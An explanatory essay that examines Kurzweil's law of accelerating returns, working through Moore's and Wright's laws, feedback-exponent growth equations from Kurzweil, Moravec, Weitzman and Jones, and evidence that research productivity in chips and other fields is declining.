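# How technological progress becomes exponential, and how far it can be predicted

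## The claim, its origin and its terms

The law of accelerating returns, named by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is his thesis that technology improves exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. In a popular form of the thesis, a field such as medicine or transport advances at a steady, unremarkable pace while people work on it by older means, then switches to rapid and predictable doubling once a technology that is itself improving takes over the work. The best-known doubling trend is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years.

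### Linear and exponential growth

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and the time it takes to multiply by two is its doubling time. Here are both, starting from 1:

| Year | Linear (add 1 a year) | Exponential (double every year) | Height of the exponential on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
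| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | 9.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The last column rises by 0.3 every year, which is why an exponential trend appears as a straight line on such a chart. Salim Ismail, the founding executive director of Singularity University and a leading populariser of the thesis, illustrates the same numbers with a walk in an interview with Jonathan Low, *We Are Animals With Tools* (2021). Thirty ordinary steps cover about thirty metres, but if each step is twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover a billion metres, or 26 times round the Earth.

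Proponents most often plot price-performance, the amount of a technology's useful output that a fixed sum of money buys. For computers this is usually calculations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. According to Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it did in 2005. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in some eighteen years, which agrees with the doubling time of about sixteen months that he gives elsewhere in the book. He contrasts this growth with the evolution of the brain, which grew by a constant amount of roughly one cubic inch every 100,000 years.

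Growth at any constant percentage is exponential, however small the percentage, and writers on this subject often forget this. Ismail tells Low that cars improve by about 2 per cent a year and contrasts this with exponential change, though 2 per cent a year is exponential growth with a doubling time of 35 years. *Exponential Organizations* (Ismail, Malone and van Geest, 2014) makes the same mistake in retelling a well-known study by the investor Vinod Khosla of forecasts for the mobile phone industry. In 2002 analysts predicted growth of 16 per cent a year, and in 2004 they predicted 14 per cent, but each time the industry doubled within two years. The book concludes that experts "always projected linearly", but these forecasts were exponential, with doubling times of four or five years. The analysts got the rate badly wrong, which is weak evidence about whether people can think in exponentials.

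### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the thesis at length and contrasts two ways of predicting the future. On the "intuitive linear" view, progress will continue at its recent pace, while on the "historical exponential" view, the pace will keep rising as it has before. Kurzweil thinks that even sophisticated commentators assume a constant pace, partly because a short piece of an exponential curve is nearly a straight line.

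The arithmetic supports his claim. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every *T* years reaches 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. A straight line with the same starting point and initial slope reaches 1 + 0.693 × *t*/*T*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a doubling time of ten years, the curve reaches 1.072 after one year and the line 1.069, a difference that few measurements could detect. After ten years the values are 2 and 1.69, and after a century they are 1,024 and 7.9. Someone with a few years of noisy data therefore cannot tell from the shape alone whether growth is exponential or linear. Telling them apart requires data covering a good part of a doubling time, and preferably several doubling times.

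Kurzweil's doubling time for the overall rate of technical progress is also ten years. He concludes that the 21st century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Counting every decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives roughly this figure (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460), while a continuously rising pace gives about 14,800. The unit of progress is a bigger problem, because Kurzweil measures overall progress by the time between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and which changes count as fundamental is a matter of judgement. Computing power per dollar is much easier to check than overall progress.

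Kurzweil has varied the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to biological evolution, and added that information-based technologies allow the most precise measurement. His 2024 formulation is narrower: information technologies get exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". The scope of this version depends on what counts as an information technology, and Kurzweil defines the term broadly. In a 2013 interview for the Computer History Museum, he included anything whose information content can be measured, such as our biology. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 essay in The Christian Science Monitor, he included nanotechnology, along with a coming generation of solar panels. Such a broad definition makes the thesis harder to test. If a field counts as an information technology only after its costs have begun to fall exponentially,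 no field can be a counterexample.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also makes a stronger claim, that growth is "double" exponential, meaning the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. He estimated that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In 2024 he reported a doubling time of sixteen months, so it had not kept shrinking.

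### Fields that change pace

Medicine is Kurzweil's main example of a field about to speed up. *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, an extract from the 2024 book, describes most medical progress so far as a "linear process of hit-or-miss efforts". Researchers could not explore all possible treatments systematically, so much depended on luck, as with penicillin. Kurzweil expects AI to find new drugs, and digital simulations to start replacing human trials by the end of the 2020s. Medicine would then become an information technology and progress at the same rate as other information technologies, as he believes genome sequencing already does.

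"Linear" here describes a way of working, one attempt after another, not growth by constant amounts. In Kurzweil's own figures, life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 39 to 49 years between 1880 and 1900, but only from 74 to 76 between 1980 and 2000, after medicine had turned from infectious diseases to chronic ones. By this measure, progress under the older medicine was slowing, not constant.

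Ismail made the change of pace into a general rule. He and his co-authors credit Kurzweil with discovering that, when a field moves to an information-based environment, its development "jumps onto an exponential growth path" and its price-performance doubles every year or two. Ismail made a stronger claim to Low, saying that any domain or industry that becomes "information-enabled" begins to double its performance about once a year, and "Once the doubling pattern starts, it doesn't stop." A later book by Ismail, Peter Diamandis and Michael Malone, excerpted in OpenExO's *The Foundational Underpinnings for ExOs*, puts the number of technologies on such a path at more than a dozen.

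Kurzweil attributes the growth to each advance helping to design the next. Ismail gives the same reason for computers, but his rule for other fields requires only that they come to be powered by information. His leading example is photography, where a film photograph cost about a dollar and a digital one costs next to nothing. After that one large drop, the cost can hardly fall further. Such a drop can destroy a company (the book's example is Kodak) without leading to repeated doubling. Repeated doubling required digital photography to keep drawing on something that was still improving, such as the chips inside the camera.

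### Moore's law and Wright's law

Both men start from Moore's law. Gordon Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), though popular accounts, including OpenExO's *The Curve of the Modern World*, describe him counting transistors on Intel's chips. He argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore saw no reason why this should not continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975, but he called the longer term more uncertain. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, by then at Intel, reported in 1975 that the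 projection had come true and reduced the future pace to a doubling every two years. His wording, as quoted by WikiChip, was tentative: the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. The change reduces growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. Later writers have generalised Moore's law to other technologies, saying that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time.

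Wright's law relates the cost of a unit to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than to time. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed it in 1936 from the costs of building aircraft. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate. The cost of the *Q*th unit is *c*(*Q*) = *c*(1) × *Q*^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). With a learning rate of 20 per cent and a first unit that costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. If the factory closes for ten years, the cost stays the same under Wright's law but keeps falling under the generalised Moore's law. The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals.

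### One-way change and acceleration

Technology changes mostly in one direction because people keep what they learn. Nobody has to rediscover a recipe that someone has written down. In Kurzweil's account, DNA records the results of evolution's experiments, and human technology differs from the tool-making of other species because it leaves a record of each stage.

Keeping past gains, though, is not enough to produce more than steady progress. A workshop that finds one improvement a year and never loses any has ten after ten years and a hundred after a hundred. Its stock grows along a straight line because the search goes no faster in the hundredth year than in the first. Kurzweil's figure for the brain fits this pattern. Genes preserved the gains, but the brain still grew by the same amount, one cubic inch, every 100,000 years.

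Progress accelerates only if the stock of improvements raises the rate at which new ones arrive. Suppose the workshop improves its own tools, so that it finds one new improvement a year when it has ten, two a year when it has twenty, and so on in proportion. The stock then grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in a little over seven years. If doubling the stock increases the yearly number of new improvements but doesn't double it, progress still speeds up, but growth is slower than exponential. An improvement that doesn't help anyone find the next one, such as a better kettle, adds to the stock without changing the pace.

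Kurzweil's example of a tool that does help is computer-aided design, which lets engineers use today's computers to develop the next generation faster. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He has expressed both loops in a short set of equations.

### Four claims in one

Proponents of the thesis usually combine four claims: that improvement speeds up further improvement, that a slow field can join a fast trend, that exponential progress continues after any one method reaches its limits, and that people can predict its course. Each claim can be true without the others, so evidence for one does little to support the rest.

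Feedback does not guarantee that growth continues. Kurzweil himself gives the example of rabbits in Australia. More rabbits breed more rabbits, but the growth ends when food and space run out. He accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to reach its ceiling no later than 2019. He argues that a new method takes over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and he counts five such methods in computing since the 1890s. But feedback does not ensure that a replacement will be ready when the old method reaches its limit. A field without feedback might also find a replacement by luck, or because somebody spent more on the search.

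A field can also improve quickly without a feedback loop of its own. Cameras improved along with chips, although better photographs don't help anyone design the next chip. A technology may improve itself rapidly and still do little for a neighbouring field where some slow step remains. In medicine that step could be the human trial, which is why so much of Kurzweil's forecast for medicine depends on simulations that can replace it.

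Forecasting is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. Moore projected ten years ahead from the recent trend in manufacturing costs, and his projection did not depend on chips helping to design chips. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, as saying that Moore's law is merely "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac is right, the trend was predictable because companies aimed at it, and it would become irregular once they stopped. Conversely, real feedback could produce progress in bursts whose timing nobody can predict.

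Kurzweil (2006) says that some things are hard to predict, but that he can give a figure "likely to be correct" for the cost of computing in 2010 or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012. He also expects such trends to survive political resistance. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he compares ethical controversies over biotechnology to stones in a stream, with the water running around them. This prediction is about how societies behave, so trends in the cost of chips cannot establish it.

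## How a process that speeds itself up becomes exponential

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil sets out the mathematics of his thesis in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses three variables. *V* is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *t* is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

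*V* = *c*₁*W*

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants, and d*W*/d*t* is the rate at which knowledge is growing at a given moment. Putting the first equation into the second removes *V* and leaves d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows by a fixed fraction of itself, like money earning compound interest, and the solution is

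*W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.1 per year, knowledge doubles every 6.9 years. Computing power is a fixed multiple of knowledge, so it doubles at the same interval.

### Adding resources that grow

These equations give a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil believed that the doubling time of computing had become shorter during the twentieth century. He explains the change by the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, which he takes to grow exponentially: *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power and resources multiplied together:

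d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

To solve this, divide both sides by *W*. The left side becomes the proportional growth rate of knowledge, which is the rate of change of its natural logarithm. Integrating both sides from time 0 to time *t* gives

ln(*W*/*W*₀) = (*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) × (e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)

and therefore

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) × (e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)]

where exp[*x*] is another way of writing e^*x*. This is double exponential growth, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. The proportional growth rate rises in step with resources, so each doubling of resources halves the doubling time of knowledge. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year at first and that resources grow at 5 per cent a year. The doubling time starts at 6.9 years and falls to about seven months after 50 years. Knowledge has by then multiplied by about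 5 billion. With constant resources it would have multiplied by 148.

The equations leave out the second feedback loop that Kurzweil described in 2001, in which better computers attract more investment. *N* depends only on the date, so resources would keep growing at the same rate even if computers stopped improving. If people instead devoted just 7 per cent more resources to computing each time its power doubled, *N* would be proportional to *V*^0.1, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to *W*^1.1, and the solution would reach infinity at a finite date.

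### The feedback exponent

All these cases are easier to compare in a more general equation:

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*^φ

The feedback exponent, φ, measures how strongly a technology's present level raises its rate of improvement. Doubling *W* multiplies the rate by 2^φ. With φ = 0 there is no feedback, with φ = 0.5 the rate rises by 41 per cent, and with φ = 1 it doubles. A negative φ means that progress makes further progress harder, perhaps because people found the easy improvements first.

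For any φ other than 1, the solution is

*W* = [*W*₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)*kt*]^(1/(1−φ))

The table shows the results for a quantity that starts at 1, with *k* = 0.1.

| Time | φ = −1 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 50 | 3.3 | 6 | 12 | 148 | – |
| 100 | 4.6 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

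With φ = 0.5, the process speeds itself up, and after 50 years it adds 3.5 times as much per year as at the start. But its percentage growth has fallen from 10 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, so the curve bends downwards on a logarithmic chart. Feedback alone is therefore not enough for exponential growth. If all outside inputs stay constant, φ must equal 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. With *k* = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, the first three doublings take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. With φ = 1, each takes 6.9 years. With φ = 1.5, the first three take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and the doubling times keep shrinking so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so the equation must fail before then, when something it leaves out, such as energy or materials, runs short.

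Any φ above 1, however slightly, makes the quantity infinite in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) writes the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n* and finds that a quantity starting at 1, with *k* = 1, becomes infinite at time *n*. An exponent of 1.1 gives a time of 10, and an exponent of 1.001 gives a time of 1,000. If the exponent is exactly 1, the quantity keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

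A φ slightly above or below 1 would also show up in a long record. With φ = 0.9, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, so after ten doublings the doubling time is twice what it was. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001. Over 32 doublings, φ = 0.9 would make the doubling time about nine times as long, and φ = 1.1 would cut it to about a ninth. A steady doubling time over such a period would therefore be strong evidence that φ is very close to 1, provided that human effort had stayed constant.

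If research effort grows exponentially, progress can be exponential with much weaker feedback. Multiplying the right side of the general equation by research effort *R* makes the proportional growth rate of *W* equal to *kR*/*W*^(1−φ). For φ below 1, this rate settles at a constant once *W*^(1−φ) grows as fast as *R*, so if effort grows at a rate *g*, knowledge eventually grows at *g*/(1 − φ). With effort growing by 4 per cent a year, knowledge eventually grows by 8 per cent a year if φ = 0.5, by 4 per cent if φ = 0, and by 2 per cent even if φ = −1. Because growing effort can produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart without any feedback, economists have to measure effort as well as progress to tell whether feedback is present.

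### Does computing power rise in proportion to knowledge?

Kurzweil assumes both proportionalities without estimating either. To support the first, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, he points out that technical knowledge accumulates in increments, and compares this to the brain, which evolutionary psychologists believe evolved module by module. This is a reason to think that computing power rises with knowledge, but not that the two rise in proportion.

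Kurzweil fits a curve to historical data on calculations per second per $1,000. But the curve depends only on the calendar year, not on knowledge or resources, so even a perfect fit would not confirm his explanation of what causes the growth. The curve also implies a doubling time of about eleven months in 2023, shorter than the sixteen months he reported in 2024.

The first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *c*₁*W*), is hard to test because knowledge has no agreed unit. If we define a unit of knowledge as whatever adds one unit of computing power, the assumption is true by definition. Whether growth is exponential then depends on whether doubling computing power doubles the rate at which it rises. The assumption is a factual claim only if knowledge is measured separately from computing power, for example by counting innovations.

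Kurzweil considers his assumption cautious because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. His examples include a better type of circuit, more efficient wiring on the chip, pipelining (starting one instruction before the previous one has finished) and faster algorithms. Three independent innovations that each double a computer's speed make it eight times as fast, whereas it would be only four times as fast if their gains were added. On this view, computing power rises exponentially with the number of innovations.

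This reply weakens the derivation more than it supports it. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already worked out what follows if each addition to knowledge, *W*, multiplies computing power, *V*, so that *V* = exp(*W*). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, then *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which he calls "a regular Moore's law". One innovation a year that makes computers 40 per cent better would double their power about every two years without any feedback. If computers make the discoveries instead, at a rate proportional to their power, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's appendix has a similar equation with the same outcome.

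If the gains from innovations multiply and people's effort is constant, a steady exponential would suggest that faster computers have done little to speed up discovery. Kurzweil's feedback loop produces an exponential only under the more modest assumption that the gains add.

Moravec thought *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or less effective, and searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation. He still got infinite growth in finite time with weaker relationships, including *V* = exp(√*W*) and *V* = *W*². The last of these would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Of the relationships he tried, only *V* = *W* gave exponential growth.

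Suppose that computing power is proportional to knowledge raised to the power *a*, and that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power raised to the power *b*. The feedback exponent for knowledge is then *a* × *b*, and growth is exponential only if this product is 1. Kurzweil sets both *a* and *b* to 1, but other pairs would also work, such as *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2. He gives no reason to expect the product to be 1 in practice.

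He also has a second route to double exponential growth that doesn't need growing resources. After rejecting solutions that reach infinity, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, he adds a logarithmic term:

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

Starting from *W* = 1, the solution is the double exponential *W* = exp(e^*t* − 1). Kurzweil explains the extra term as a network effect. When a network such as the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so he takes the total value of a network with *n* users to be proportional to *n* × log(*n*). But a network's value to its users differs from the rate at which knowledge grows, and he chose this term partly because double exponential growth matched the trends he saw. The result also depends on the exact form of the equation. The right side equals *W*(1 + ln *W*), and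 Moravec showed in 2003 that squaring the factor in brackets brings back infinite growth in finite time.

### Does knowledge grow in proportion to computing power?

Kurzweil's second assumption is that twice the computing power produces knowledge twice as fast. Chip designers benefit from faster simulations, but they also have to decide what to simulate, build the chip and test it. If computation takes half the time needed for an improvement, doubling its speed cuts the total time by a quarter, so improvements arrive a third faster. Doubling the speed again raises the rate by only another fifth, and even infinitely fast computers would only double the original rate. The feedback exponent in this example starts at about a half and falls towards zero as computers improve, unless the other steps speed up too.

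People are also missing from the equations. If *V* were zero, nobody could learn anything about building computers, although people designed the first ones without any. Moravec (1999) considered it most realistic to let people work at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Adding a constant human contribution *h* to Kurzweil's own first model gives

d*W*/d*t* = *h* + *cW*

If knowledge *W* starts at zero, then after *t* years *W* = (*h*/*c*)(e^(*ct*) − 1). If *h* is one improvement a year and *c* is 0.05, there are 5.7 improvements after five years, compared with 5 from people alone. After 20 years there are 34, compared with 20, and after 60 years there are 382, compared with 60.

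This is the simplest version of the change that Kurzweil expects in medicine, from a steady pace to an exponential one. The change is gradual, and the curve has no visible break even after about 14 years, when computers contribute as much as people. Growth becomes exponential only because the two contributions are added together, so computers could go on finding improvements if everyone stopped work. If every improvement also needs an hour of somebody's attention, a fixed number of people can make only a limited number a year, and growth becomes linear again.

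### Growth from recombining ideas

Economists have another explanation for why progress might feed on itself, which relies on combining ideas rather than on better tools. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station that develops better plants by cross-pollinating the varieties it already has. Each successful cross can then be used in further crosses.

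The number of pairs of ideas that could be combined grows roughly as the square of the number of ideas. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 100 form 4,950. If people turned a fixed share of all pairs into new ideas every year, φ would be about 2 and the stock of ideas would become infinite within a finite time.

Weitzman argues that people's ability to process potential ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth, because there will be plenty of ideas to process. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on theories of innovation, describes his model, in which innovation requires research effort as well as ideas. At first a society usually has enough resources to investigate every possible combination of ideas, and progress accelerates. Once there are too many combinations to investigate, progress depends on the resources available, and the acceleration slows. The article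 uses this to explain why economic output per person has grown at a remarkably consistent rate for a century although the number of possible combinations has exploded. Growth is exponential (φ = 1) if resources for research grow in proportion to the stock of useful ideas, and linear if they are constant.

In Weitzman's model, combinations play almost no part in determining the growth rate, which the economist Charles Jones found disappointing. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives them a larger part. It treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, which makes 2^*N* possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, 20 give more than a million, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. New ideas can also become ingredients. Each recipe has a random productivity, and most are useless, but the economy uses only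 the best one found so far.

The best recipe improves much more slowly than the number of recipes grows. After researchers have evaluated *K* recipes, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in *K*. If the distribution of productivity is thin-tailed, meaning that extremely good recipes are extremely rare, a new record also tends to be only slightly better than the old one. For example, if productivity follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a productivity above *x* is e^(−*x*), the best of *K* recipes has a productivity of about ln *K*. That is roughly 7 for 1,024 recipes and 14 for a million. *N* ingredients give 2^*N* possible recipes, and the logarithm of 2^*N* is about 0.693 × *N*, so the productivity of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients. When the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity grows exponentially at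 the same rate.

The number of ingredients grows exponentially in this model because the number of researchers does. Jones's equation is d*N*/d*t* = α*R*^λ*N*^φ, where *R* is the number of researchers, α is a constant, λ allows for people duplicating one another's work, and φ is again the feedback exponent, which he takes to be less than 1. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *g*, the number of ingredients eventually grows at λ*g*/(1 − φ). With a constant number of researchers and φ = 0, researchers would add the same number of ingredients each year and productivity would grow linearly, because the rapid growth in the number of combinations only offsets the increasing rarity of better recipes.

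The result also depends on how rare the best recipes are. Jones works out the consequences for several standard distributions, always with the number of ingredients growing exponentially:

| Distribution of productivity across recipes | Growth of the best recipe's productivity |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | Linear |
| Normal | Exponential, at half the rate of the ingredients |
| Exponential | Exponential, at the same rate as the ingredients |
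| Lognormal (thicker tail) | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto (thick tail) | Faster still |

Nobody can observe the productivity of recipes that people have not tried, so Jones tests his model indirectly. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, the productivity of recipes follows a Pareto distribution, the number of recipes grows only exponentially, and each new record improves on the last by the same percentage on average. A constant flow of record-breaking ideas therefore produces exponential growth. If the distribution has a thin tail, the improvements are smaller, so the flow of such ideas has to keep rising to sustain exponential growth.

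Kortum wanted to explain why US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the number had risen to 186,000. Legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later inventions. Their yearly number quadrupled between 1900 and 1980, though unevenly, since it fell steeply in the Second World War and changed little between 1950 and 1980. Academic publications grew by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year from 1970 to 2020, depending on the database. This evidence favours Jones's model over Kortum's, but any theory in which a growing number of researchers make ever smaller improvements would predict the same.

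A study of US patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which Jones cites, gives more direct evidence that inventors combine ideas. The share of patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. These figures do not show whether recombination speeds up progress. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether it might instead slow progress by crowding out fundamentally new ideas.

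The most doubtful part of Jones's model is how it treats people's capacity to examine ideas, which Weitzman emphasised. The eleventh ingredient doubles the number of recipes from 1,024 to 2,048, while the forty-first adds more than a trillion. With φ = 0, researchers can evaluate all the new recipes with the same effort in both cases. Jones replies that people may reject most bad ideas without spending any time on them, as chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of lines of play. He also notes that research teams have grown. This may be because evaluating the best recipes now takes more people, which would make φ negative in his model.

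A model based on combinations can also produce the general feedback equation. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) assumes that a researcher can draw on only *A*^φ of the stock of knowledge *A*, with φ between 0 and 1, and can therefore form 2^(*A*^φ) combinations. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of a stock of 100, but only 100 out of a stock of 10,000. In the model's limiting case, discoveries rise with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so the rate of discovery is proportional to *A*^φ. With φ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in knowledge then makes each researcher ten times as productive.

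The feedback exponent thus measures how well researchers can find and absorb what others already know. Agrawal and colleagues expect better search technology to raise it. They also consider the case where discoveries rise as a fixed power of the number of combinations, which AI could help bring about by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Any power above zero eventually makes growth explosive. In the limit where the power approaches zero and φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does too.

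## Whether better tools or more researchers sustain the growth

A rival explanation for steady doubling is that more and more people are looking for improvements. In this account, each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so better tools alone would not sustain the pace. Economists developed the idea to explain the growth of whole economies, and some have since tested it on single technologies, including computer chips.

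### Effort and research productivity

The account starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10 per cent a year, each contributes 0.01 percentage points. If the same 10 per cent later takes 2,000 researchers, research productivity has halved. The identity is true by definition and doesn't explain why productivity changes. For that, economists use a production function for ideas, which has the same form as the equation for new ingredients in Charles Jones's recipe model:

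d*A*/d*t* = θ*S*^λ*A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *S* is research effort, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and φ is the feedback exponent. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5.

In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, λ and φ both equal 1, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth and a larger number produces faster growth. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen a great deal while growth had not sped up, and he proposed a φ below 1.

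As in the recipe model, if effort grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of the technology, *g*, then settles at

*g* = λ*n*/(1 − φ)

Suppose that λ = 0.8, φ = 0.6 and research effort grows by 5 per cent a year. Technology then grows by 0.8 × 5/0.4 = 10 per cent a year, while research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year. Past progress helps, because each time the technology doubles, the same number of researchers can add 52 per cent more to it per year. But they would have to add 100 per cent more to keep growth at 10 per cent, and additional researchers make up the difference. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 10 to 5 per cent a year over 25 years.

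### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research effort and growth separately. For the United States as a whole, it found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Research productivity had fallen by even more, a factor of 41, because growth had also slowed somewhat.

But figures for a whole economy can be misleading. If companies keep inventing new kinds of product, researchers are spread over more of them, and the effort devoted to each product may not rise. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual products, diseases and firms. Where they had spending figures, they divided them by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

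| Field | Measure of output | Measure of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip, growing by about 35 per cent a year | R&D spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Effort up 18-fold from 1971 to 2014; productivity down 6.8 per cent a year |
| Corn | Yield per acre | R&D spending on better seeds | Effort up 23-fold from 1969 to 2009; productivity down about 10 per cent a year |
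| Cancer | Years of life saved by falling death rates | Publications reporting clinical trials | Years saved per publication, per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006 |
| US listed companies | Growth in sales, market value, staff or sales per worker | Each company's R&D spending | Productivity down about 10 per cent a year on average |

They also found that research productivity declined in drug discovery. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to fall, so finding improvements may get easier for a while before it gets harder. For crops, the result depends on which research they include. Including research on pests and weeds reduces the yearly decline for corn to about 6 per cent and turns the decline for cotton into a slight rise.

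The figure for chips matters most here because Moore's law is the main evidence offered for the law of accelerating returns. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That estimate depends on which companies' spending is counted. The paper's alternative counts range from about 8 to 26 times, excluding much higher figures for Intel alone.

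### How strong is the feedback in chips?

These numbers contradict Kurzweil's second model, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power times resources. In that model, 18 times the resources would make the growth rate 18 times as high, and transistor counts would now double about every 40 days.

Better computers can still help in designing computers. In continuous terms, an 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is growth of 6.7 per cent a year, and a doubling every two years is growth of 34.7 per cent a year. If λ = 1, the formula for steady growth gives 1 − φ = 6.7/34.7, or a φ of about 0.8. The alternative counts of effort give values between about 0.78 and 0.86. This feedback is strong, but too weak on its own to keep the doubling time constant.

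The same equation can estimate what would have happened if effort had stayed at its 1971 level:

| Years after 1971 | Growth in transistors per chip, effort rising 18-fold | Growth with constant effort | Doubling time with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 81 | 4.7 years |
| 43 | 3 million | 1,100 | 7.8 years |

A thousandfold improvement with no increase in staff would have been about 2,700 times smaller than what the chip industry achieved. On a logarithmic chart, the curve would have visibly flattened within two decades.

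This calculation is rough. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, so that λ is only 0.5, the same data imply a φ of about 0.9. Constant effort would then have produced a 10,000-fold improvement and a final doubling time of about five years. The chip data cannot determine λ and φ separately while effort and progress both grow steadily. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), researchers at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, survey methods for estimating such exponents, from naive calculations to Bayesian inference, and conclude that serious obstacles remain.

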